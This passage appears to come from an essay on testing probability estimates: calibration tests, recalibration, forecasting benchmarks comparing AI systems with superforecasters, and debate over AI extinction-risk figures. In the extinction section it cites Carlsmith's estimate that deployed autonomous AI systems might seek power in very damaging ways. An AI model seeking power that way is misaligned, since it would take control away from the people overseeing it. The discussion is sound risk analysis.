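A statistical model's agreement with the data used to build it is weak evidence that its probabilities are accurate, because the builders chose the model for that agreement. This is the optimizer's curse applied to models instead of options. Testing the model on a randomly held-out part of the data is better, but those cases still come from the same hospitals and years. Testing it on cases from a different place or a later period is stronger. Of the models discussed earlier, the Norwegian cancer model failed this test in Indiana, and Epic's sepsis model ranked patients much less well in Michigan than its developer had reported.

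A model can pass a test on new data and still fail later. Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were visiting doctors with flu-like illness. Its developers chose, from 50 million common queries, those that best matched past CDC figures. In 2009 they reported that the model's estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with CDC figures from a later season, which they hadn't used to build it. The model then missed the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and Google revised it. But people's searches and Google's search engine both changed, and David Lazer and colleagues showed in 2014 that the revised version had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. A simple projection from the CDC's own two-week-old figures was more accurate.

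A test on past data also has to withhold anything that wouldn't have been available when the prediction was needed. Epic's model had looked better than it was because its test included such information. The problem is worse with language models, since their training data may include the outcome. The surest protection is to ask for predictions about events that haven't happened yet and wait for the outcomes.

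### Questions with known answers

Some probability estimates can't be checked against outcomes. If experts say that a dam has a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing in a given year, it will almost certainly survive the year whether they are right or off by a factor of ten. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, developed a method, now called the classical model, that tests the experts instead.

An analyst can test experts by asking them ten or so calibration questions from the same field along with the questions that matter. The analyst knows the answers to the calibration questions or will soon learn them, and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives a low number that she thinks the true value has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle number that it is equally likely to fall above or below, and a high number that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. If she is calibrated, about nine in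 ten true values will fall between her low and high numbers, with about half of those on each side of her middle number. Her first score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least as badly as she did. An expert whose ranges contain only five of ten true values scores very low, because a calibrated expert would do that badly only about once in 600 times. Her second score measures how informative her answers are, and it is higher when her ranges are narrower. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight in the combined estimate, and usually gives no weight to experts whose first score is too low.

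In 2017, Abigail Colson and Cooke used 33 studies to test whether weighting experts by their performance on calibration questions improves a panel's combined estimate. In each study they set the weights using 80% of the calibration questions and scored the combined estimate on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in 1,000 if there were no real difference. The advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions the performance-weighted panels were somewhat less well calibrated than equally weighted panels, so a decision maker who mainly fears overconfidence has less reason to use performance weights.

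Ten questions are also a small sample. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time still has a 38% chance of getting at least eight of ten right. The method assumes that people who do well on the calibration questions will do well on the questions behind the decision, which may be about a more distant future or a rarer kind of event.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, applied the same idea to panels of language models that estimate risks such as the chance of a successful cyberattack. The true values of these risks can't be observed, so they tested the panels on a similar quantity that can be, the success rates of AI agents on published hacking tests. They hid one agent's result at a time and had a panel of five simulated experts estimate it from the rest. Panels built on the two strongest models were off by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared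 with 12 to 20 for the average of the other agents' results. When the researchers also hid the names of the agents and tests, the estimates lost most of their connection with the actual success rates, which suggests that the panels had been using relevant evidence.

The panels had more trouble judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the test. On one test, the biggest miss came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent the panel had seen. Lorenz and Fritz treat these checks as necessary conditions, so an estimator that fails any of them is disqualified, but one that passes them all could still be wrong.

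### Comparing with similar past cases

The weakest of the four tests needs no record from the source. It compares the estimate with the frequency in a reference class.

Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo gave a well-known example of checking an estimate against similar cases in 1993. Kahneman had once worked with a team that was writing a school curriculum, and its members estimated that they would finish in 18 to 30 months. He then asked one of them, an expert on curriculum design whose own estimate was in that range, how long similar teams had taken. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken at least seven years. He also thought the present team was slightly below average. He had known all this when he made his estimate but hadn't thought to use it. The team carried on, and the work took eight years. Kahneman and Lovallo call a forecast built from the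 details of the case at hand the inside view, and one built from the results of similar cases the outside view.

Flyvbjerg turned the outside view into a procedure for public works. Planners collect the cost overruns of similar finished projects, find the distribution, and raise their own estimate accordingly. In British guidance from 2004, a rail planner who would accept an even chance of going over budget adds 40% to the basic estimate, and one who would accept only a 20% chance adds 57%. The procedure was first used on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Its planners had raised their basic estimate of £255 million to £320 million to allow for surprises. Reviewers added 57% to the basic estimate instead and got £400 million. The line that opened in 2014 followed a partly different route and cost £776 million, so the £400 million estimate can't be checked directly, but it may also have been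 too low.

The main difficulty is choosing the reference class. NASA rejected the record of solid-fuel rockets because those rockets carried no crew. Such objections can be reasonable, and an analyst can handle them by trying several classes and checking whether the answer changes. Every plausible class of rockets had failed far more often than the managers' estimate implied, so NASA could have seen that something was wrong with the estimate without deciding which class was best.

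A reference class doesn't distinguish between its members. Someone who gives every railway the same 57% has no resolution within the class, and the figure will be too high for well-run projects and too low for the others. The reference class is still a good starting point for an estimate, and a way to check how far the details of a case have moved the estimate away from it.

### Correcting a source that fails

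A source that fails a calibration test may still be useful after recalibration. This is simple for the overconfident forecaster, who used only two values. When a forecaster uses many values, the observed frequencies are noisy, and the standard method is isotonic regression, which finds the correction that best fits the record without reversing the order of any two forecasts.

The algorithm for finding it, called "pool adjacent violators", dates from 1955. Suppose a forecaster has used five probabilities, 20 times each.

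| Stated probability | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 of 20 | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 9 of 20 | 45% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 8 of 20 | 40% | 42.5% |
| 70% | 11 of 20 | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 15 of 20 | 75% | 75% |

The frequencies rise with the forecasts except in one place, where the events she put at 30% happened 45% of the time and those she put at 50% happened 40% of the time. With only 20 forecasts in each group, that difference is probably luck. The algorithm merges the two groups, giving 17 events in 40, or 42.5%. If the merged group had then been out of order with a neighbor, the algorithm would have merged those too, and so on until every group was in order. A person with a threshold of 43% who used the unmerged frequencies would act when the forecaster said 30% and hold back when she said 50%.

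Gopalan and colleagues prove that people with different thresholds don't need different corrections, even though they care about different errors, provided that corrections keep the forecasts in order. On the record used to fit it, the correction produced by pool adjacent violators does at least as well as any other order-preserving correction under every proper scoring rule, and therefore for every threshold. Earlier researchers had shown this for some proper rules, including the Brier score.

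The proof shows that each merger is harmless. If an order-preserving correction gives the 50% group a higher probability than the 30% group, although the 50% group's events happened less often, then moving one or both probabilities until they are equal brings them closer to the observed frequencies, or at least no further away. Under a proper scoring rule, moving closer never worsens the score. So some best correction always gives both groups the same probability, and the algorithm can merge them regardless of who will use the forecasts.

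Gopalan and colleagues also prove that, with enough past forecasts, the correction does nearly as well on new forecasts from the same source. Halving the allowed gap in performance takes roughly four times as many past forecasts. The guarantee no longer holds if the forecaster or the kind of question changes. It also doesn't cover corrections that reverse the order of the forecasts, so if her 50% events are less likely than her 30% ones, isotonic regression will not swap them.

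### Gaming a calibration measure

A forecaster who knows that people will judge her by her calibration can improve it without knowing more about the weather. Suppose she has said 50% on nine days and it rained on four of them. On the tenth day she is certain of rain. If she says 100%, her 50% group stays slightly off, at four in nine. If she says 50% and it rains, the group becomes five in ten and her calibration is perfect, but a walker who trusts her hears 50% on a day when she was certain of rain. The Brier score, where lower is better, would give her 0.25 for saying 50% that day and 0 for saying 100%.

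*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (2026) calls a calibration measure truthful if, whatever process generates the events, a forecaster can't expect to lower her error by reporting something other than the real probability. The usual measures are far from truthful. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) considers events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between one third and two thirds. An honest forecaster who knows each probability gives a different number every time, so each group of identical forecasts contains a single event, whose observed frequency is 0 or 1. Her expected calibration error is about 0.48. Somebody who knows nothing and says 50% for 100 such events gets about 0.04. Always stating the base rate also gave a lower error than honest forecasting on every other measure known when that paper appeared, including several that don't group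 forecasts.

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) points out that such a measure can favor the less informative of two sources merely because it gives coarser probabilities. Part of the remedy is to square the gap in each group instead of taking its absolute value. Luck then adds the same expected penalty however finely the forecasts are divided, so lumping them together brings no advantage. The groups have to be fixed without looking at the outcomes.

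A measure that protects decision makers is harder to make truthful. Qiao and Zhao prove that when forecasts come one after another, no measure can at once give a small error to someone who says 50% for fair coin flips, limit the regret of everyone who acts on the forecasts, and be truthful. The conflict arises because a tiny change in a forecast near someone's threshold for acting can flip their decision. They also show that the conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities vary a little at random, as they probably do in practice, and they construct a measure that works in that case.

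It is simpler to pay a forecaster by a proper scoring rule and use the calibration table only to find what needs correcting. The forecaster could still pick easy questions, so someone else should choose them, and skipped questions should count toward the score. ForecastBench, an ongoing test of AI forecasters, scores a missing forecast as if it had been 50%.

### Options nobody has tried

A walker finds out whether it rained with or without an umbrella, so every day adds to the record. In most decisions, the choice limits which outcomes can be observed. A surgeon who operates never learns what would have happened without the operation, and a bank learns only whether the people it lent to repaid. A cautious bank's record can therefore show that its estimates are calibrated for safe borrowers, while the estimates it used to reject everyone else remain untested.

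A model can therefore be calibrated and still give dangerous advice about a change of policy. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues described models trained on the records of pneumonia patients, which had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than others. That was true because hospitals sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have sent home some of the patients at greatest risk.

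Forecasts about policies are also hard to test. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) distinguishes how likely a recession is if the Democrats win the next election from whether a Democratic victory would cause one. An answer to the first question can be scored only if they win. Even then it doesn't answer the second, because it may reflect the fact that a bad economy helps the opposition win. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute are testing AI forecasters on the strategy game Freeciv, where they can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens instead. It is not known how well skill in a game carries over to real policies.

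Outside games, the best available test of a probability estimate is a randomized trial. If a coin decides who gets the treatment, the two groups otherwise differ only by luck, so each group's results indicate what would have happened to the other. To have a good chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60%, researchers need nearly 400 people in each group. Detecting rare harms takes far more. The 1976 swine flu vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated. A trial that vaccinated 5,000 people would almost certainly have found no extra cases, and by the 3/n rule it could only have ruled out rates above about 1 in 1,700.

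Rolling out an action in stages can help reveal rare harms. The first 500,000 vaccinations would have produced about five extra cases, enough to raise questions before tens of millions more people were vaccinated. Small pilots can also mislead because the full program may not resemble them. After a trial in Tennessee found that children learned more in smaller classes, California cut class sizes across the state in 1996. Its schools had to hire thousands of new teachers at once, many of them inexperienced, which offset some of the benefit.

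Some drastic actions can't be tried on a small scale first. Evacuating a tenth of a city, for example, wouldn't show whether a volcano will erupt. The probability of an eruption can still be tested, because an eruption, like rain, doesn't depend on what people decide to do.

### People with measured records

For most of history nobody checked political forecasts against what happened. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that respected Cold War analysts disagreed fundamentally about where the conflict was heading, and began collecting predictions. By 2005 he had more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts. On average the experts did little better than giving every outcome the same probability, and worse than simple extrapolation. Events they called impossible happened about 15% of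 the time.

In 2011 IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year tournament with about 500 questions on world affairs, such as whether a given leader would still be in office on a given date. Five research teams took part. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with Barbara Mellers and Don Moore, recruited thousands of volunteers and scored every forecast with the Brier score. It beat IARPA's control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and the agency then stopped funding the other teams.

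The project also randomly assigned its volunteers to different conditions. A training course of about an hour made people roughly 10% more accurate, and people who worked in teams did better than those who worked alone. After each year the organizers named the top 2% of forecasters superforecasters. About 70% of them stayed in the top 2% the next year, although the optimizer's curse implies that a group picked for its scores should disappoint. Only about 2% would have stayed if the scores had been pure luck, but the superforecasters also now had the advantage of working with one another.

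These people have the kind of record that NASA and the CDC lacked in the cases described earlier. It covers questions that resolve within about a year, on subjects with plenty of news and history.

### ForecastBench and the AI forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute built ForecastBench to compare AI systems with superforecasters. As Epoch AI explains, the benchmark's questions cover only events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have learned the answers in training. Half the questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and software generates the other half from databases on subjects such as prices and armed conflicts. ForecastBench reports a Brier Index, which converts the Brier score into a percentage, with 100% for perfect forecasts and 50% for someone who always forecasts 50%.

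In late 2025, Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* put the superforecasters ahead by 0.017 Brier points and projected that AI would catch up around November 2026. In July 2026, sooner than projected, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked slightly above them on the market questions. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, a difference at least as large as the one between their overall scores would arise by chance about 41% of the time. For the xAI and Google DeepMind systems, the figure was 14% to 16%. "Statistically indistinguishable" means that the data don't show a clear difference, which can also happen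 when there are too few data to detect one.

The human forecasts are the weak point of the comparison. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the institute was comparing AI systems that keep improving with a single round of human forecasts from July 2024. Good Judgment, which grew out of Tetlock's project, has an interest in the result because it sells superforecasts, but its facts are right, and the institute lists the old baseline among its own caveats. The superforecasters worked largely alone and had little chance to update, while in practice they discuss their forecasts and revise them. The humans and the latest systems also haven't answered any of the same questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

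Good Judgment also asked whether the AI systems were forecasting or copying market prices. For market questions, ForecastBench shows every participant the market's price from ten days before the forecasts are due. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, calculates the score a participant would get by copying them.

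| Forecaster, market questions, August 2026 | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters (2024) | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI | 76.6 |

Of 527 forecasters with enough resolved questions, 442 did significantly worse than the market price they had been shown. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating it, but neither result is statistically significant after correcting for the 527 tests. Dominus argues that this correction is too strict for those two, because other people had singled them out beforehand. The superforecasters' result depends on only 57 market questions. In AI forecasting and elsewhere, a forecaster's score means little until it is compared with what a simple rule would have scored using the same information.

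The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but doesn't appear to have published results by early December. Good Judgment expects that the results of a second one-off round would also go out of date, and would prefer a continuing contest with updates.

Other contests already use fresh human forecasts. Each season, the forecasting site Metaculus sets its professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. The professionals won by an average of 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 their lead was 0.26 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, though four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, bots held five of the top ten places in August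 2026, according to de Neufville (2026) in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier he had written that such systems couldn't compete with the best people, and he has since been working with an AI forecasting company.

Scores from a small forecasting contest can depend heavily on one result. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reports a Brier score of 0.086 for the company's forecasters on 16 races, against 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. Those scores assumed a Democratic win in Alaska, where officials were still counting votes. If the Republican won instead, the scores would be 0.108 and 0.130. That one race could therefore change the superforecasters' score by 0.022, more than their initial lead of 0.015 over Polymarket.

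A good record on elections and prices doesn't show that a forecaster is reliable on other questions. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking two AI systems for the chance that Americans will catch half as many colds by 2040. One answered 7% and the other 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%. The agreement is reassuring, but all three may have started from the same published facts, and the outcome is 14 years away. Forecasts about AI can already be compared with outcomes. Alexander reports that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize Problems by the end of the year, and it did.

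## Are probabilities for unprecedented events worth using?

We can score people who forecast elections and prices because we regularly learn the outcomes. Nobody has a track record of forecasting human extinction or the effects of a technology that doesn't exist yet. A person can still assign such an event a probability and use it in an expected-utility calculation. Whether this improves the decision depends on how much of the probability is a guess and how badly people would decide without it.

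### Invented numbers and intuition

Yudkowsky objected to the collider figures because their inventors had no basis for them. He writes on Read the Sequences that he accepts the laws of probability but thinks people often can't do the required calculations, while their brains have other ways of handling uncertainty. A baseball player catches a fly ball without assigning probabilities to where it might land, and would probably do worse if he tried. If a person has only a feeling of uncertainty, Yudkowsky advises using that feeling directly instead of translating it into "one in a thousand". He makes an exception for numbers with any real numerical basis, which he expects to work better than a vague feeling.

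The opposite view, that even a guessed probability is worth using, is common among effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by titotal, traces this view to an old blog post by Alexander. On this view, people who say "I don't know" usually know something. Someone who has never looked up the population of Tanzania still knows that it is more than ten and less than a trillion, and a guess puts that knowledge to use. A guess can also be used in calculations, which people do badly by intuition.

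The usual illustration is the mammogram problem. Suppose 1% of women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers but gives a false alarm for 9.6% of women without cancer. Of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of them test positive. Of the other 9,900, about 950 test positive. A woman who tests positive therefore has an 80 in 1,030 chance of having cancer, or 7.8%. The physician David Eddy reported in 1982 that most doctors he asked estimated about 75%.

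Now suppose a doctor knows how good the test is but has forgotten how common the disease is, and has to guess.

| Her guess at how common the cancer is | Chance of cancer after a positive test |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 0.3% | 2.4% |
| 1% (correct) | 7.8% |
| 3% | 20% |
| 10% | 48% |
| No calculation, intuition only | about 75% |

Even a guess ten times too high produces a better answer than intuition. To reach 75% by calculation, she would have to believe that more than a quarter of the women had cancer. If she is considering a drastic treatment with a threshold of 50%, every guess in the table correctly leads her to hold back, while intuition leads her to go ahead. For a biopsy with a threshold of 2%, however, a guess of 0.1% would wrongly lead her to send the patient home, while intuition would correctly lead her to order the biopsy.

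A guessed probability is less useful on its own than as an input to a calculation. Suppose someone guesses that a new kind of computer has a 5% chance of breaking down in any month, when the real figure is 20%, and a breakdown would cost her $100. She will turn down a $10-a-month repair plan, which is worth buying only if the chance of a breakdown is above 10%, and lose $10 a month on average. But she will back up her files, which is worth the trouble at any probability above a fraction of 1%. Someone who would say only that the computer might break has no reason to make either choice.

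Alexander's side is therefore right about problems like the mammogram one, where two of the three inputs come from records and the error in the third is small compared with the error of intuition. Yudkowsky's side is right about the collider, where Ord and colleagues had to guess both of the inputs that mattered, and one of those guesses could have been off by many orders of magnitude. But his advice to rely on feelings also has a limit. The baseball player's feelings are good because he has tried to catch thousands of balls and seen each time whether he succeeded. People have had no such practice with events that have never happened, so their intuitions about them are as untested as the probabilities they assign.

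### The reference class problem

A probability can also come from real records and still be the wrong one. Suppose that 1% of 60-year-old men die within a year, 2% of those who smoke, and 0.5% of those who run marathons, and that nobody has data on men who do both. The records then support three different probabilities that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will die this year. Narrower groups match him more closely but contain fewer people, and the group that matches him perfectly contains only him, so its death rate will be either 0% or 100%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and John Venn discussed it in the nineteenth century.

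Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem arises for every account of probability that is informative enough to guide action, not only for those that define probability as frequency, as people often assume. Someone who thinks of probabilities as degrees of belief still has to decide which frequencies should shape his belief about a man who smokes and runs marathons. Hájek proposed treating every probability as relative to some condition. The man's chance of dying is 2% given that he smokes and 0.5% given that he runs marathons, and the two statements don't conflict. But Hájek conceded that this doesn't tell the man which figure to use when he buys life insurance.

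The problem is milder for someone who makes many predictions. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025) argues that statistical methods can then reduce it efficiently, even though they can't solve it for an individual. Suppose two models rely on different groupings of patients, and for 1,000 people one model says 20% and the other 40%. Those 1,000 people form a group of their own, and we can observe how many of them fall ill. If 200 do, the second model was wrong about them, and if 300 do, both were. Correcting the models and repeating the process will leave them with few large disagreements. The method needs many cases on which the models disagree, and outcomes for all of them, so it can't be applied to a forecast of human extinction, which has only one case.

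### Three ways to derive a probability of extinction

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction have drawn more of this criticism than any other. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case against them in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept people making such forecasts and companies using them, but object to governments relying on them, because a government that restricts what people may do owes those people a justification. A forecaster can try to convince a skeptic by induction, deduction or subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI extinction risk.

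Induction means estimating a probability by counting similar past cases. Car insurers can choose among several sets of past drivers, but the choice might change their estimate by only 20% or so. Choosing similar cases is harder in politics. Tetlock has pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For extinction from AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps to show whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

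Plentiful data don't guarantee a usable estimate either. titotal gives the example of terrorism. Researchers have fitted a curve to the death tolls of more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years, and extending it to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously, because the data cover about three orders of magnitude and the extension covers seven more. A slight downward bend in the curve would make the answer 1,000 times smaller.

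Deduction means calculating the probability from a theory of how the event would come about. This works fairly well for asteroids. Researchers can use thousands of small impacts to estimate how quickly impacts become rarer as they get larger, and physics and nuclear test data to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests everywhere. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some researchers have estimated when human-level AI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. Narayanan and Kapoor find such assumptions far weaker than the ones about asteroids, and point out that they don't address loss of control.

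Another approach is to break the event into steps and guess the probability of each. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute gives an example by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who considered advanced AI systems that plan and act on their own. He gave a 65% chance that building them would be feasible by 2070, an 80% chance that there would then be strong incentives to do so, a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than superficially attractive unsafe ones, and a 65% chance that some of the deployed systems would then seek power in very damaging ways. These multiply to about 14%. Lowering each estimate by 10 points would give 6%, and raising each by 10 points would give 25%.

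Steps like these narrow the question, but multiplying their probabilities can mislead if the estimates ignore connections between the steps. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. He had assumed a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination. As titotal explains, Silver probably ignored the fact that a candidate strong enough to survive the early stages is also more likely to survive the later ones. Carlsmith's figures avoid this mistake if he estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, but each figure still came from his own judgment.

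The third way is to rely on judgment directly. Narayanan and Kapoor say that this only excuses the forecaster from explaining where the number came from, and that without evidence or theory a forecaster can only make up a number. They note that forecasters' written reasons for their extinction estimates are mostly speculation that anyone might offer. For example, one forecaster imagined AI wiping people out by cooling the planet so that computers would run faster.

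### Can a track record show who is right?

A forecaster might still earn trust by having been accurate in the past, even if she doesn't explain her methods. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would believe a forecaster who announced that aliens were about to land just because she was good at forecasting elections. They add that extinction forecasts take too long to check, and that ordinary accuracy scores barely change when a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events.

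Narayanan and Kapoor support the last claim with a thought experiment. Forecasters F and G both know the true probability of every event they forecast, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does the same, except that it reports 1% whenever the true probability is lower. F is the better forecaster, but they calculate that it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F would have the better logarithmic score, and on the order of a trillion with the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could detect such an overestimate in practice.

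The calculation assumes that F and G forecast different events, so differences in luck hide the difference in skill. If both forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels, and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough under either score. Only about 1,000 of these would concern events with a probability below 1%. G's error is also mild, and larger errors take fewer forecasts to detect. If a forecaster says 1% for events that happen one time in a million, 300 such forecasts without a single event would be enough to reject her 1% by the 3/n rule. A few hundred independent questions about rare events can therefore reveal large overestimates, but no such set of questions exists for events that resemble extinction.

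Narayanan and Kapoor think there are good reasons to suspect that published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Unsure forecasters also have a reason to report the upper part of their range, because the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty for a forecast of 0% if the event happens.

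This last reason is weaker than the others. Suppose a forecaster considers it equally likely that the true risk is 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001%. Under a proper scoring rule she should report the average, which is about 0.34%, or 34 times the middle value. An expected-utility calculation also needs the average, so her report isn't inflated, though it may look that way. But the 1% possibility contributes nearly all of the average, so her report is only as good as her reason for taking that possibility seriously.

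The size of the estimate matters because so many lives are at stake. With 8 billion people alive, a 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% risk means 800,000. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that policymakers who use the 1% estimate will conclude that they should stop AI development, based on a figure that no method supports.

### What defenders of such probabilities reply

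Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published a few months earlier, defends probabilities for one-off events, including those involving AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the essay and say they largely agree with it. They accept such probabilities in principle but think the existing estimates of extinction from AI lack support.

Alexander first argues that the alternative to numbers is vaguer language. Humans are "very unlikely" to reach Pluto by 2050, and also "very unlikely" to reach the Andromeda Galaxy, but the second would require new physics. Percentages can show that the second is much less likely. Words also mean different things to different people. Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, described an experiment in which 23 NATO officers translated phrases such as "probable" and "highly unlikely" into percentages and disagreed widely about many of them.

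He also denies that a probability has to express how much its author knows. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and so does a coin that someone believes is biased without knowing in which direction. Anyone who wants to know how much evidence supports a probability can ask. His argument is correct for a single bet that has to be made now, since the expected utility is the same for both coins. It is less helpful to someone who can wait, because a few practice flips would change the estimate for the second coin and not for the first. A policymaker therefore needs to know both the probability and how much evidence supports it, and Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint is about the evidence.

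Alexander points to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with an excellent record, as evidence that judgment can produce useful numbers. If they give a president a 17% chance of impeachment, an oil trader would do better to use 17% than a figure of his own. But that is because events they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, so the example shows the value of a tested source. Alexander grants that probabilities about AI deserve less confidence than probabilities about impeachment, but argues that a number is still the best way to state a weakly held opinion. He writes that someone who knew nothing at all should say 50%, and that anyone who objects must be relying on knowledge, such as the fact that most technologies don't destroy the world.

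Other forecasters have replied to Narayanan and Kapoor more directly, pointing out that refusing to give a number doesn't remove the estimate from the decision. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is likely to increase the risk of extinction, and that good policies should help even if the risk is negligible. Both statements depend on views about probabilities, and readers have no better record for checking those views than for checking a forecaster's number. A commenter under their essay asked why good policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that people who make decisions about complex topics already rely on implicit forecasts, their own or someone else's.

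Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom should have to justify the policy. People can accept this political principle and still want to know which policy has the higher expected utility.

A second reply is that a change in a forecast can be informative even when the number itself is poorly supported. In December 2021 the forecasting site Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The combined forecast was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, and Russia invaded on February 24. Over the same weeks, the US president called an invasion a distinct possibility and a commentator insisted that it would not happen. For AI, the Forecasting Research Institute has begun asking its panel old questions again, as in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

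The comparison with Ukraine is limited because troops massing on a border were strong evidence and the outcome was known within weeks. People who disagree about AI also disagree about which events should raise or lower their estimates. Someone who starts at one in a million and someone who starts at 10% could both respond sensibly to every piece of news for years and still have estimates that differ by a factor of thousands.

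### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion would bring such people closer to agreement. From June to October 2022, it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 participants, roughly half superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics or other threats. They answered questions alone, then in teams, and wrote out their reasons. The institute paid for accurate forecasts and for arguments that helped others improve theirs. Because payment for long-range forecasts could not wait until 2100, it scored them by how well participants predicted one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring.

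The two groups still disagreed at the end. The medians below come from the institute's post with Hadshar, except those in the last row, which come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023). The institute counted any event that left fewer than 5,000 people alive as extinction.

| Chance of human extinction | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
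| From AI, by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| From AI, by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| From AI, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 1% | 6% |

For AI by 2100 the medians differ by a factor of eight, and individual answers were much further apart. The middle half of the AI experts' answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The institute reports that few participants changed their minds, even the most active ones. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, and that this was easier on questions whose answers would never embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI gave extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones.

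Superforecasters took the risk seriously despite their low estimates. When the institute asked participants how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent such disasters, both groups gave AI the largest share, so the eightfold difference in their probabilities had little effect on that decision.

The experts were not a neutral sample. According to the institute's report, about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's suspicion that worried people are more likely to take part, though it doesn't show that those people are wrong.

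### How much the wording and the audience matter

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, and the results give reason for caution about all such numbers. When asked for a percentage, the graduates gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI by 2100. In a follow-up survey, the institute gave them examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete the phrase "1-in-X". The median was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. Because the follow-up changed two things, it can't show whether the examples or the format mattered more. titotal thinks either version may have biased people toward the size of number it suggested, since everyday percentages rarely go below 1%. A member of the institute's staff expected a smaller effect among people used to working with probabilities, but the tournament didn't test this.

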